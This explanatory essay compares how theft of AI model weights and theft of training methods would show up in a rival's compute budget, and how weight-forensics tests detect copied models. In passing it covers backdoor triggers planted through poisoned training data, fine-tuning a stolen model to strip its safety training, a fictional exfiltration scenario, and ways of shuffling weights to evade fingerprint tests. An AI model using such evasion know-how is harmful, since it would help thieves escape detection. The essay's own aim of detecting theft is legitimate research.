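# How stolen AI weights and stolen AI methods would show up differently in a rival's use of compute

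## Weights, methods and the compute behind a model

An AI model's capability depends largely on how much computing power, or compute, goes into building it and how well the developer uses that compute. A developer sometimes releases a model that performs better than observers would expect from its known compute. The developer may have found better techniques on its own, have access to more chips than outsiders think, or have trained the model on the outputs of a competitor's model, a practice called distillation. It may also have stolen either the weights of a competitor's finished model or the methods for building such models. These two kinds of theft lead to different uses of compute afterwards.

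### Training and running a model

A large language model consists of billions of learned numbers, called weights or parameters, and an architecture, the fixed design that governs how those numbers combine. Given some text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of one. Developers produce the weights in two stages, pretraining and then post-training. During pretraining, the model works through trillions of tokens of text, and after each batch an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to make the true next tokens more probable. Researchers track this stage by the pretraining loss, a number that falls as the predictions improve. Much of post-training is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and an algorithm strengthens whatever led to good attempts. Jared Kaplan (2026), chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic, writes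 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that reinforcement learning teaches models to solve science problems, write code and behave as helpful assistants. Running the finished model, for customers or for the developer's own staff, is called inference.

Researchers count compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications. To process one token, a model multiplies each weight by some value and adds the result to a running sum, so inference takes about two operations per parameter. Training requires the same forward calculation and then a backward one, about twice as expensive, that works out how each weight should change. That makes six:

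training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

inference compute ≈ 2 × parameters × tokens processed

Many recent models are "mixtures of experts", which send each token through only some of their weights. For these models, the parameters in both formulas are only the active ones, meaning those a given token passes through. The formulas are approximations and leave out some compute that grows with the length of the text.

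A hypothetical model with 50 billion active parameters and 20 trillion training tokens takes 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP to pretrain and 10¹¹ FLOP for each token it later reads or writes. Inference therefore has used as much compute as pretraining only after the model has processed 60 trillion tokens, three times the number it was trained on. This factor of three holds for a model of any size, and it gives an idea of how much compute someone saves by obtaining a model without training it.

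In post-training, a model uses compute at the inference rate to generate attempts, then at the training rate to learn from them. Post-training used to be a small part of training compute. According to the research group Epoch AI, pretraining made up 90 to 99 percent of the total when EU legislators were drafting the AI Act. Reasoning training, a form of post-training in which models learn to work through problems at length, has since made pretraining's share of compute a poor guide to capability. Epoch AI compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1, a reasoning model probably built on top of it. The score on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, rose from 48 to 77 percent, and the extra training likely used less than a tenth of the compute of GPT-4o's pretraining. Part of the gain came from letting o1 think for longer at inference. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) relays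 figures from Kaplan's article that agree with this. GPT-4o, o1 and the later o3 have almost the same pretraining loss but score 127, 142.5 and 149 on an index that merges many benchmarks. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than any of them and scored 137.

### Four lines of a compute budget

A developer's compute spending falls under four lines.

| Line | What it pays for | How the cost arises |
|---|---|---|
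| Experiments | Trial runs at various scales, tests of ideas, models that never come out | Many training runs, most of them far smaller than the final one |
| Pretraining | The released model's pass through its training text | 6 × parameters × tokens |
| Post-training | Reinforcement learning and other refinement of the released model | Generation at 2 × parameters per token, learning at 6 × parameters per token |
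| Inference | Running the finished model | 2 × parameters per token |

Pretraining and post-training together make up the final training run, which produces the released model. Most public compute estimates refer to this run, but it accounts for a small part of what developers spend on compute for research and development (R&D). Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that it made up 9.6 percent of OpenAI's $5 billion of R&D compute in 2024. For two much smaller Chinese companies that disclosed their spending when they went public, they found 12.3 percent (Z.ai, out of $216 million) and 22.6 percent (MiniMax, out of $141 million). The rest went mostly to experiments, which here include generating synthetic training data. The MiniMax figure is uncertain because about 40 percent of the company's estimated training compute comes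 from one video model that could have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million. Because these percentages measure spending, and experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do, the final run's share of computing operations is probably higher.

Outsiders seldom see how many operations a developer ran, so they have to estimate the number from a chip count, a sum of money or a few details in a technical report. Denain and Wu convert FLOP to dollars by dividing a run's FLOP by what one chip achieves in an hour and multiplying by the chip's hourly price. They assume Nvidia's H800, with a peak of about 10¹⁵ operations per second, of which pretraining uses 15 to 35 percent, and a price of $1.50 to $3.00 an hour. The imaginary model above would then cost $7 million to $34 million to pretrain. Working back from dollars to FLOP would involve the same nearly fivefold uncertainty. Counting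 a company's chips can also mislead, because the compute a developer uses differs from the compute it owns (Epoch AI, *AI Chip Users Documentation*, 2026), and some developers rent most of theirs.

### What a thief gets from weights and from methods

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by the American research organisation RAND (2024), describes a model's weights as the product of the compute, data and algorithmic improvements used in training. Reproducing the weights from scratch requires all three, but someone who has copied them needs only compute for inference and the model's architecture, which the structure of the weights may reveal. RAND estimated that inference cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, compared with a reported $78 million to train GPT-4. The weights of a frontier model (one among the most capable of its time) fill terabytes of storage, so defenders have some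 chance of noticing the transfer if someone steals them.

Methods are harder to pin down. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, the second RAND report, call them algorithmic insights and define them as novel techniques, methods or design know-how that materially improve AI systems. The definition covers three kinds of know-how:

- what improves training, such as architectures and ways of curating data;
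- what improves a model after pretraining, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback;
- what makes a finished model cheaper to run or better in use.

"Methods" here means insights that are not already public, and excludes weights and raw datasets. The same insight may exist in code, in a document and in a researcher's memory. Some of the most valuable insights are short enough to leak through an overheard phone call, so stealing methods need not involve a large transfer of data.

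Brass-Gershovich and colleagues write that a stolen weight file gives a thief "immediate, deployable capability", because the thief can run or fine-tune the model with no research of its own. A stolen insight lets the thief build models, and can be applied to one generation after another. But it is of little use to a thief without the compute, data and engineers to carry it out, who might at best sell it or use it to close one particular gap. The paper's example is reinforcement learning from human feedback. Someone who had obtained the technique before its publication would have had no model to deploy, but could have made every language model they later trained far more usable.

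The same report notes that access to weights can reveal some of the innovations that went into them, so a theft of weights may also be a partial theft of methods. The reverse is not true, because the methods do not contain the trained model.

A developer with stolen weights can skip pretraining that model. With stolen methods, it still has to do the pretraining, but can run fewer of the experiments it would otherwise have needed to find those methods. Distillation adds inference on a competitor's model, which the developer may pay for as a customer. If the explanation is uncounted compute, the developer has saved no compute, and the outsider's estimate of its compute budget is too low.

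### Effective compute and the efficiency multiplier

Two developers can spend the same number of operations and end up with models of very different quality. Effective compute, E, puts the difference into a single factor:

E = m × C

Here C is training compute and m is the efficiency multiplier, the compute a fixed reference recipe needs to reach a given capability divided by the compute the developer needs to reach it. With m = 5, a run of 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP reaches the same capability as a 10²⁵ FLOP run under the reference recipe.

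An outsider who wants to estimate m needs a rule that connects compute with capability. The usual working assumption is that capability rises in proportion to the logarithm of E, so that every doubling of effective compute adds the same amount. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, fitted a rule of this kind. They first placed 179 models on one capability scale by combining 1,324 scores from 38 benchmarks; GPT-4 came out at 1.60 and GPT-5 at 2.65. Then they took three families of Meta's Llama models, each family trained at several sizes with the same recipe, and fitted

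capability = k × ln(C) + b

The average slope k was 0.168, so a doubling of compute adds about 0.12 units, roughly a ninth of the distance from GPT-4 to GPT-5. A better recipe appears as a higher b. Raising b by Δb has the same effect on capability as multiplying compute C by m = exp(Δb / k).

Suppose a reference model took 10²⁵ FLOP to train and scores 2.0, while a rival's model took an estimated 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP and scores 2.3. To gain 0.3 units, the reference recipe would need about 6 times as much compute (exp(0.3 / 0.168) ≈ 6), or 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The rival seems to have used a twelfth of that, so m ≈ 12.

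This figure depends heavily on the slope, which ranged from 0.12 to 0.20 across the three Llama families. Over that range, the rival's m falls from 24 to 9. If the two models had scored the same, the slope would have dropped out of the calculation and m would just be the ratio of the two compute figures, so comparisons at equal capability are safer. They also avoid most of an objection that Lewis (2026) raises in *General capability*, that no measure of AI capability has units of constant size. If he is right, a gain of 0.3 may mean something different near the bottom of the scale than near the top, but two models with equal scores remain roughly comparable.

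Errors in C matter just as much. If the rival had actually used 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, four times the estimate, its m would be 3. Outsiders make such mistakes about less secretive companies too. By Faisal's account, Anthropic disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models it released that year had taken less than 10²⁶ FLOP, far below what outsiders had assumed. Anyone using the outside estimates would have underestimated Anthropic's m.

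Scores can also mislead. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* points out that a fixed limit on inference cuts off the longest tasks first and can make a model look weaker than it is. Good tools, by contrast, raise a score without additional training.

A recipe may not have a single m. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, treat the multiplier as a function of compute, f(C), so that training with the new method on C / f(C) operations matches training with the old method on C. They trained small models of two designs, the transformer, which current language models use, and the older LSTM. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a lenient loss threshold, and 29 times as much to reach a stricter one. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*,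 gives an example with invented numbers in which mixture-of-experts designs cut the compute needed by a factor of 1.1 at 10²⁰ FLOP and a factor of 4 at 10²⁵. A stolen method could therefore be worth much less to a thief with a small cluster than to its owner.

The gains from separate methods also do not simply multiply. When Gundlach and colleagues combined the improvements they had tested individually, they got a factor of 7.9, while the product of the individual gains was 21.7. They found that the measured rate of progress depends on the recipe chosen as the reference, so two values of m are comparable only if they use the same reference recipe.

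The m that an outsider calculates is a residual. It includes the effect of anything that raises the score but is missing from the estimate of C, such as distillation, unreported chips and benchmark scores that overstate the model's ability. Stolen weights can inflate m without limit, because a thief that used almost no compute for training would seem to have an enormous multiplier even if its own engineers were no more efficient than anyone else's.

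### When an observation counts as evidence

Whether a multiplier of 12 is evidence of theft depends on how often such a figure would appear without theft. The likelihood ratio measures this by dividing the probability of the observation if theft took place by its probability under some other explanation. A ratio well above 1 supports theft over that explanation, and a ratio below 1 counts against theft. If the ratio is exactly 1, the observation does not help choose between them, however suspicious it looks. The probability of theft itself depends on both the ratio and how plausible theft was beforehand.

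An alarm that Ho and colleagues built for a different purpose illustrates how false positives weaken evidence. It looks for sudden jumps in the pace of AI progress. On simulated data without any jump, it still went off in 38 percent of cases on average, and in between 14 and 54 percent depending on the conditions. Even if it never missed a real jump, it would be only about 2.6 times (1 / 0.38) as likely to go off with a jump as without one. Ho and colleagues therefore recommend it for flagging cases that deserve a closer look.

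A high multiplier is similarly ambiguous. Stolen methods make it probable, but so do a gifted research team, distillation and an undercounted stock of chips, and the likelihood ratio between stolen methods and any of these may be close to 1. A likelihood ratio can also differ a good deal from one alternative to the next. For example, if a rival reached the frontier without any visible large pretraining run, ordinary independent progress would be a poor explanation, but a run on uncounted chips would explain it easily.

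## What stolen weights predict about compute

A developer that steals a finished model skips the experiments and pretraining needed to create it, so it uses compute mainly for inference. How much compute the theft saves depends on the model.

### Training a model and running one copy

Suppose a company trains a model with 10²⁶ FLOP. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, gives the same figure as the threshold in a US executive order on AI, which is now defunct. The example rests on these assumptions:

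- The company uses Nvidia's H100, a chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. Each chip sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second during training, about 40 percent of its peak.
- The run lasts 100 days.
- The model has 2 trillion parameters at 8 bits (one byte) each, and every token passes through 400 billion of them.
- During inference a chip sustains only 10¹⁴ operations per second, because generating text token by token leaves it waiting for data from memory.
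- An hour on one chip costs $1.50 to $3.00, the price Denain and Wu use for the similar H800.

One chip performs about 3.5 × 10²¹ operations in 100 days (8.64 × 10⁶ seconds), so finishing the run in that time takes about 29,000 chips and costs roughly $100 million to $210 million.

The model's weights take up 2 terabytes. Twenty-five H100s have enough memory to hold them, but running the model also requires memory for the text being processed, which raises the number to about 32, or four servers of eight chips each. One copy running on these servers processes about 4,000 tokens per second across all its users and costs $0.4 million to $0.8 million a year. In that year it uses about 10²³ FLOP, a thousandth of the compute used to train the model.

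| Budget line | Company that trained the model | Thief running one copy |
|---|---|---|
| Experiments | Perhaps 3 to 9 times the cost of the final run | Near zero |
| Pretraining | Most of 29,000 H100s for 100 days | Zero |
| Post-training | The rest of that run | Zero, or some fine-tuning |
| Inference | Depends on the number of users | 32 H100s for as long as it runs |

The range for experiments is based on the shares of R&D spending that Denain and Wu found at three companies. If those shares hold here, the thief saves more on experiments than on the training run. Assuming a different chip speed or number of bits per parameter would change the chip counts by a factor of two or three, which matters little when training took 900 times as many chips as running one copy takes.

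Serving the public with about 1,000 copies of the model for a year would take some 32,000 chips and use as many operations as the training run did. Ord considers a future in which training compute levels off while developers use a hundred times more compute for inference. In that case, a thief whose stolen model was used about as widely as the leading ones would need far more compute to run it than the victim had used to train it. The inference line of the table can therefore be anything from tiny to enormous, and only the first three lines distinguish the thief. Ord also points out that a company can spread inference over many sites, while a training run benefits from having its chips in one place. A thief would therefore not need the kind of giant data centre that is easiest to track.

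### A multiplier too large to believe

Suppose the thief spends 10²³ FLOP on fine-tuning to strip out the safety training and give the model a new name. The result performs as well as the original, which took 10²⁶ FLOP, so the thief appears to use compute 1,000 times as efficiently as the victim. According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, better algorithms raised effective compute about threefold a year between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, a 1,000-fold gain takes more than six years. A company that has only just equalled its rival's best model is unlikely to be six years ahead of that rival in algorithms.

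The huge multiplier would also appear in only one model. Researchers who have found better methods can reuse them, so their next model should be efficient too. The thief's next home-grown model would fall back to the thief's usual multiplier, so a spike limited to one model is clearer evidence of stolen weights than a high multiplier alone.

But an outsider seldom knows how much compute went into a rival's model, and a thief can publish an invented training run. The outsider can sometimes check whether the developer had enough chips for the run it describes. With 3,000 H100s, the run in the example would take about 970 days. If the developer claimed to have finished in one year, it would have needed either hidden chips or a recipe almost three times as efficient as the victim's. A developer with 100,000 H100s could have finished in a month, so its chip count would not indicate whether it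 had stolen the weights.

### The jump and the plateau

Stolen weights give the thief a finished model but not the ability to build its successor. If the stolen model is more capable than any the thief can build, the capability of the thief's best model should jump to that level and stay there until the thief can build a better one.

If a developer trails the leader by twelve months and advances at the same pace, it will match the leader's January model the following January. If it steals that model in March, it gains ten months of progress at once and then stands still for ten months. For a developer only six months behind, the jump and the plateau each shrink to four months. If it normally releases a model every four months, outsiders would see one improvement of twice the usual size and then a release with no improvement, which they could mistake for normal variation between releases.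 The pattern is therefore hardest to spot in the developers closest to the frontier. Lohn (2026), in *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*, puts Chinese models about half a year behind the American leaders.

The jump could also end below the victim's level. As a rule of thumb, Ord treats a tenfold increase in inference as worth 0.7 of a tenfold increase in pretraining. If a thief could run only a hundredth of the victim's inference on each task, it would lose the equivalent of 1.4 orders of magnitude of pretraining, so its copy would perform like a model with about a twenty-fifth of the pretraining. The rule works best for mathematics, programming and other tasks where long reasoning helps, so a thief short of chips might match the victim on quick questions and fall behind on hard ones.

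Meanwhile, the stolen weights lose value. Ord, using Epoch AI's figures from 2024, estimates that the cost of training a model of a given capability falls about fourfold a year. At that rate, one year after the theft, an honest competitor could train an equivalent of the example model for $25 million to $50 million.

A second theft would add a second plateau, with each plateau at the level of one of the victim's models. Whether this happens depends on how often a thief can succeed. Banerjee suggests in *Why Steal Model Weights?* that the victim might tighten its security so much that the thief gets only one chance, but adds that many chances would not be surprising, since security is hard.

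### Running the file without the original software

The near-zero budget depends on the thief being able to use the file more or less as it stands. The thief also needs the architecture, though according to RAND (2024) the weights might reveal it. According to one answer in the forum discussion *How useful could stolen AI model weights be without knowing the architecture*, the file at least lists the blocks of numbers and their sizes, and probably gives them useful names. If the model uses one standard activation function (the simple non-linear step between layers) throughout, a thief could try the known ones in turn and keep whichever scored best.

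Another forum user is less optimistic, estimating anywhere from many months of one person's work to millions of person-years, depending on how many unpublished ideas the architecture contains. For comparison, the user says that getting Google's open model Gemma to work properly took a fair-sized effort, even with a paper describing the model and a faulty implementation to start from. These are informed guesses by forum users, and the wide range mainly shows how much the effort depends on the novelty of the design.

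Both sides of the discussion expect a thief who can take the weights to take code as well. The relative sizes support this. *Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025) compares 2 terabytes of weights with about 1 kilobyte for a month's most valuable algorithmic secrets, a ratio of two billion (the text gives "a million"). Around 1,000 employees at a leading company could probably reproduce such secrets from memory.

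The jump may then come some time after the theft, and the thief may at first need more chips per token than the victim does. Pretraining compute stays at zero in any case. But a thief with the code also has some of the methods, so its own models may improve faster than before and the plateau may be shorter than the example suggests.

### Why a thief might keep the model to itself

Outsiders can see a jump only if the thief lets them use the model, and Banerjee gives several reasons why the thief might not. A state such as Russia lacks the chips and the economies of scale to sell access more cheaply than OpenAI. Even if the stolen model had never been public, the victim could release its own best model and undercut the thief. Releasing the weights would hurt a state diplomatically, and the victim could identify the model as its own, for instance through a hidden response that only a secret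 passphrase triggers.

Banerjee considers covert uses more attractive to a thief. A thief could remove the safeguards and use the model for surveillance or weapons, sell it to another government, or use an unreleased model to speed up its own AI research. Banerjee doubts the model would sell for much, partly because open-weight models may be only a couple of months behind the frontier. Banerjee describes the post as a hasty list of motives, and it gives no evidence about actual thieves. But its commercial argument agrees with the arithmetic above, since the theft saves nothing on inference and a public service needs thousands of chips.

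Lohn, who leads a research team on AI and cybersecurity at Georgetown University, told the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission in April 2026 that China had limited reason to steal AI until recently. In Lohn's view, that is changing because leading models now offer a tactical advantage in hacking. Outsiders could not try Anthropic's model Mythos at the time, so a government that wanted to know what the model could do would have to steal it. Theft could also help China's AI industry and weaken the market for American services.

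Lohn nonetheless calls the incentives "mixed". China blocks American AI services and had not bought the American chips that Washington had recently allowed it to buy. Its government may fear depending on foreign technology, and it knows that a developer can plant hidden triggers in a model. Lohn cites research in which 250 documents in the training data were enough to create one. Anyone who steals a model's weights also gets any triggers they contain. Lohn also argues that China is trying less to build the most capable model than to get its models widely used, by giving away ones that are good enough for many purposes. A thief could release a stolen model the same way, but the victim could then examine it for fingerprints.

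If most thieves keep the model secret, the absence of a jump is weak evidence against theft. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of a weight theft is 20 percent and that four out of five thieves would never show the model to anyone. If outsiders then see no jump, the chance of theft falls only to about 17 percent. The remaining sign would be chips busy with inference for no known customers, which few outsiders could observe.

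The starting probability of theft is a matter of opinion. When Dean polled security professionals anonymously, they largely agreed that a state would steal a frontier American model before 2030. Dean judged that in December 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic could reliably stop a lone professional hacker but would struggle against criminal syndicates or insiders, let alone a state. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) write in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that if an American company soon trains a system able to replace a company's human AI researchers, China could probably steal the methods behind it and might be able to steal the weights as well.

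### Further training on top of the stolen model

Many thieves would want to adapt the model, which can take a lot of compute. According to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, reasoning training and synthetic data generation can both use significant amounts. The more compute a thief spends this way, the less unusual its efficiency looks.

| Thief's own training compute | H100s needed for 100 days | Multiplier relative to the victim's, at equal capability |
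|---|---|---|
| 10²³ FLOP | 29 | 1,000 |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 290 | 100 |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 2,900 | 10 |

In the last row, the developer has a sizable cluster, a real training run to describe and a multiplier of 10, which an outsider could easily explain without theft. The model might also end up better than the original, so its score would no longer match any existing model's. Theft still saved the developer nine-tenths of the compute, but compute alone would no longer reveal the theft.

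A thief could go further and train a new model on text written by the stolen one. Ord describes how an honest developer might do this with its own model, letting it think at length about problems with checkable answers and adding the best solutions to its successor's training data. The thief would then have its own architecture and pretraining run. Its compute budget would include everything an honest developer's would, along with an unusual amount of inference before the pretraining run began.

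### A stolen model that does AI research

The prediction of a plateau also assumes that the stolen model doesn't help build the next one. That assumption is weaker if the model can do AI research. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) describes such a case in a fictional scenario based on trend extrapolation and about 25 tabletop exercises.

The story's leading American company, OpenBrain, trains a model called Agent-2 that triples the pace of its algorithmic progress. In February 2027 Chinese spies steal the weights for DeepCent, the leading Chinese company. Using an insider's credentials, they copy about 4 percent of the 3-terabyte file from each of about 25 servers in under two hours. OpenBrain learns of the theft when a monitoring system detects the unusual transfer, long before DeepCent's use of compute could have revealed it.

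DeepCent first has to get Agent-2 running efficiently, then deploys it and trains it further. It was about six months behind OpenBrain in mid-2026 and is two months behind by August 2027. Its progress never plateaus, but it still advances at only half of OpenBrain's pace, mainly because it has less compute. After further American security measures, it will have to train its own models.

The *AI 2027* scenario attributes about half of AI progress to better algorithms and half to more compute. Tripling the speed of algorithmic progress while leaving the contribution from compute unchanged therefore doubles the overall speed ((3 + 1) / 2 = 2). A thief six months behind that stole the model on the day it was finished would ordinarily need six months to match it through its own work. At double speed it needs three, and afterwards it keeps advancing faster than before the theft.

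DeepCent's budget would look very different from the thief's column in the first table. Running AI researchers takes inference compute, and testing their ideas takes experiments. In June 2027, OpenBrain spends 6 percent of its compute running 250,000 copies of Agent-2's successor and 25 percent on experiments. If a thief divided its chips in the same way, experiments would be one of its largest uses of compute, and the pretraining of a new model would follow.

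There is now real-world evidence that AI speeds up AI research. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic's research between August and October 2026. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR estimated Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, and tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to AI assistance. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis of the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 times when it includes models from other companies. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders cannot fully check the estimate.

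Lifland and colleagues, some of whom wrote *AI 2027*, convert METR's figures into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI, which puts Anthropic five months ahead of that scenario. A thief that got the whole benefit would cut a six-month plateau to about three and a half months. It would probably get less, because its engineers may already use capable AI, so that the stolen model would add only the difference, and because the thief may lack the chips to test the model's suggestions. *My picture of the present in AI*, an essay written before METR's study, estimated that AI made engineers 1.6 times as fast but overall progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast, partly because experiments need compute as well as labour.

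METR was also confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain Anthropic's acceleration. A developer using a model it built itself can therefore improve faster than growth in its training compute would explain, so the same pattern in a rival would give outsiders little reason to suspect stolen weights. If the rival had stolen a research-capable model, its capability would jump once and then climb steadily, at a pace limited by its chips, but stolen methods could produce a similar climb.

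## Traits a copied model inherits

When a rival's compute use and capability gains fit more than one explanation, investigators can compare its model with the original. A copy keeps many arbitrary features that a separately trained model would almost never reproduce. A model trained on the original's outputs inherits different features, and a model built with stolen methods inherits fewer than either.

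### What weights, outputs and methods pass on

Before pretraining, a developer fills the weights with random numbers. Traces of this random start survive training because many different sets of weights produce exactly the same model. Reordering a layer's hidden units (its intermediate values) along with their connections, for example, doesn't change the output, and a layer with 1,000 hidden units has more than 10²⁵⁰⁰ possible orders. Zhang and Goldstein (2025), in *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology*, point out that training follows changes that reduce the model's error. Switching between equivalent arrangements doesn't change the error, so a model tends to keep the arrangement it started with. This argument is exact only for some training algorithms, which don't include the popular AdamW. Zhang and Goldstein still found strong matches in models that developers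 had trained with AdamW for trillions of further tokens.

A model trained from copied weights inherits their arrangement, which a model trained from its own random starting weights would not reproduce, even with the same design and data. Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues checked this in *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) by training two 7-billion-parameter models on the same dataset, with different starting weights and a different data order. Their tests, run at four points up to 18 billion tokens, gave results consistent with chance. A developer that steals only the methods should therefore produce a model whose parameters don't match the original's, however closely it follows those methods.

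| Trait | Copied weights | Training on outputs | Stolen methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistics of the parameters | Yes | No | No |
| Architecture dimensions | Yes, unless the thief alters them | No | Yes, if the thief adopts the design |
| Tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) and its oddities | Usually, but a thief can replace it | No | Possibly |
| Planted triggers | Yes, unless further training removes them | Rarely | No |
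| Style and typical mistakes | Yes, until further training changes them | Yes | Only through similar training data |
| The name the model gives itself | Yes, until further training changes it | Yes | No |

Matching dimensions are weak evidence of copying because developers openly reuse published designs. Zhu and colleagues' test set included six models that shared the architecture of Meta's Llama-7B but were each trained from scratch. Developers can also borrow a public tokenizer.

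A model often attracts suspicion if it gives another company's name when asked what it is. A copy would do this if the thief had left the original post-training in place. A distilled model could learn it from answers in which the other model introduces itself, and an independently trained model could learn it from chatbot conversations posted online. The name is also easy to change with an instruction placed before each conversation, such as the default one that tells Alibaba's Qwen models they are Qwen. A wrong name therefore does little to distinguish copying from distillation, and a correct name is hardly evidence against either.

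### Huawei's Pangu and Alibaba's Qwen

In July 2025 a group called HonestAGI accused Huawei of building its model Pangu Pro MoE from Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 14B. Qwen's weights are public, so the dispute was about undisclosed reuse, not theft, but the test behind the accusation would also apply to stolen weights. *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (Yoon, Chun and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, which uses the attention matrices, the weights that let a model relate each token to others in the text.

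1. Take the four attention matrices in every layer, called query, key, value and output.
2. Calculate the standard deviation of the numbers in each matrix. This gives four sequences, each with one value per layer.
3. Subtract each sequence's mean and divide by its standard deviation, so that only the pattern of rises and falls across the layers remains.
4. If one model has fewer layers, stretch its sequences to the other's length by interpolation.
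5. Correlate each sequence with its counterpart in the other model and average the four results.

The correlations between Pangu and Qwen-2.5 14B were 0.867 for query, 0.928 for key, 0.939 for value and 0.973 for output, an average of 0.927. In a comparison of twelve models, most pairs fell between 0.3 and 0.7. Pairs within the Qwen family ranged from 0.4 to 0.9.

Yoon and colleagues also looked at models with a known parent. Nvidia's fine-tuned version of Llama-3.1-70B and two community models based on Qwen2.5-7B had almost the same curves as their parents. The closest parallel to the Pangu case was Qwen1.5-MoE, which Alibaba made by "upcycling" (turning an ordinary model into a mixture of experts and training it further). Its curves were still very similar to its parent's. Pangu and Qwen also matched in the feed-forward matrices, which make up most of the rest of each layer, whereas two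 Qwen models of different sizes did not. Yoon and colleagues concluded that Huawei had probably upcycled Qwen.

Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied this the day after the paper appeared. The lab said it had developed Pangu independently, without continuing to train another company's model, and had built it entirely on Huawei's own Ascend chips, according to The Star's *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's Qwen* (2025). The Decoder's *Huawei pushes back on AI model plagiarism claims* reports that the lab acknowledged using some open-source code, which it described as properly licensed and marked. By then HonestAGI's analysis had disappeared from GitHub.

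zhangxinyue (2025) reports on the news site TMTPost that HonestAGI also pointed to a Qwen team copyright notice in Huawei's released code. A former employee claimed that Pangu reused elements of Qwen, according to ETO's *China's AI Action Plan* (2025). The copyright notice suggests that Huawei reused code, which is compatible with its denial because a developer can use someone else's code with its own weights.

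Chen, Shang and Liu (2026) criticise the statistic in *Who Built This Model?*. They applied it to independently trained models and to models of different sizes from the same series. Even with a cut-off of 0.92, on scores rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the two groups overlapped substantially, so quite different relationships can produce similar scores. Models with a shared base did score high in these tests, so the statistic seems good at catching copies, and the main worry is false alarms.

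Chen and colleagues propose a replacement statistic based on the sum of the squared weights in each matrix. The weights in a matrix usually average close to zero, which makes the square root of this sum almost proportional to their standard deviation. The new statistic should therefore give nearly the same correlations as the old one for the attention matrices. Much of the new statistic's advantage probably comes from also including the feed-forward matrices.

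On LeaFBench, a collection of models with known relationships, Zhang and Goldstein found that the statistic classified 99.6 percent of cases correctly. With the false-positive rate held at 1 percent, it caught 99.2 percent of the derived models, for a likelihood ratio of about 99. That ratio applies to the kinds of derivative in the benchmark, and it may be lower for a model as heavily altered as Pangu would be if it were derived from Qwen. Pangu's average is also only slightly above the highest correlations within the Qwen family, and the method doesn't give the probability that such a match would arise by chance. The result makes reuse considerably more plausible but doesn't prove it.

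Huawei's compute use would have done little to show whether its model was built from Qwen. Its technical report describes training on 13 trillion tokens, as many as an ordinary pretraining run might use. If Huawei did start from Qwen and then trained for that long, its compute use would have looked like that of a developer starting from scratch.

### A test with a known error rate

Zhu and colleagues designed a test that does give such a probability. It pairs each hidden unit in one model with the most similar unit in the other. If one model derives from the other, the first unit should match the first, the second should match the second, and so on. Between unrelated models, every order of matches is equally likely, because the random starting weights gave the units no particular order. The test measures how close the matches come to the original order, calculates how often unrelated models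 would come at least as close by chance, and combines the results across layers.

Zhu and colleagues applied the test to all 210 pairs among 21 models with the Llama-7B architecture. It identified all 69 related pairs, with p-values below about 10⁻³⁰⁷. The test also confirmed that Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French company Mistral, was related to Llama 2-70B. For Llama 3.1-70B, which has the same architecture but was trained independently, the p-value was 0.57, which is no evidence of a relation.

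A thief could defeat this version by shuffling the hidden units, which would not affect performance. Zhu and colleagues therefore built a second version that compares two sets of matrices within the same layer. Any shuffle that preserves the model's behaviour should reorder both sets in the same way, so their matches still agree. The second version lacks a mathematically guaranteed error rate, but its results on the 141 unrelated pairs looked like chance. It still detected a relationship after the researchers replaced individual feed-forward blocks with ones trained from scratch.

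Comparing weights both directly and with a test unaffected by rearrangement can also expose an attempt at disguise. *modelDNA* (2026), which describes a tool for checking a model's ancestry, recommends reporting cases where the direct comparison finds little similarity but the other test finds a lot. Such a mismatch suggests that someone scrambled the weights, which an honest developer would seldom have a reason to do.

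Weight tests separate copying from distillation better than any compute measure. Zhu and colleagues count a distilled model as independent if it started from its own random weights, and *modelDNA* calls distillation invisible to weight forensics "by construction". A match is therefore hard to explain by distillation, stolen methods or uncounted chips. A failure to match rules out only direct reuse, because a thief might have trained a new model on text generated by the stolen one, and the new model would pass as independent.

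Access to the weights also limits who can run a weight test. A company that keeps its own weights secret can still test a rival's published ones without trusting the rival's account of how it trained them. But outsiders would have to take the company's word for the result unless it let someone check. If the rival offers its model only through an API, a service that accepts queries and returns text, nobody else can run a weight test.

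### Testing a model through its answers

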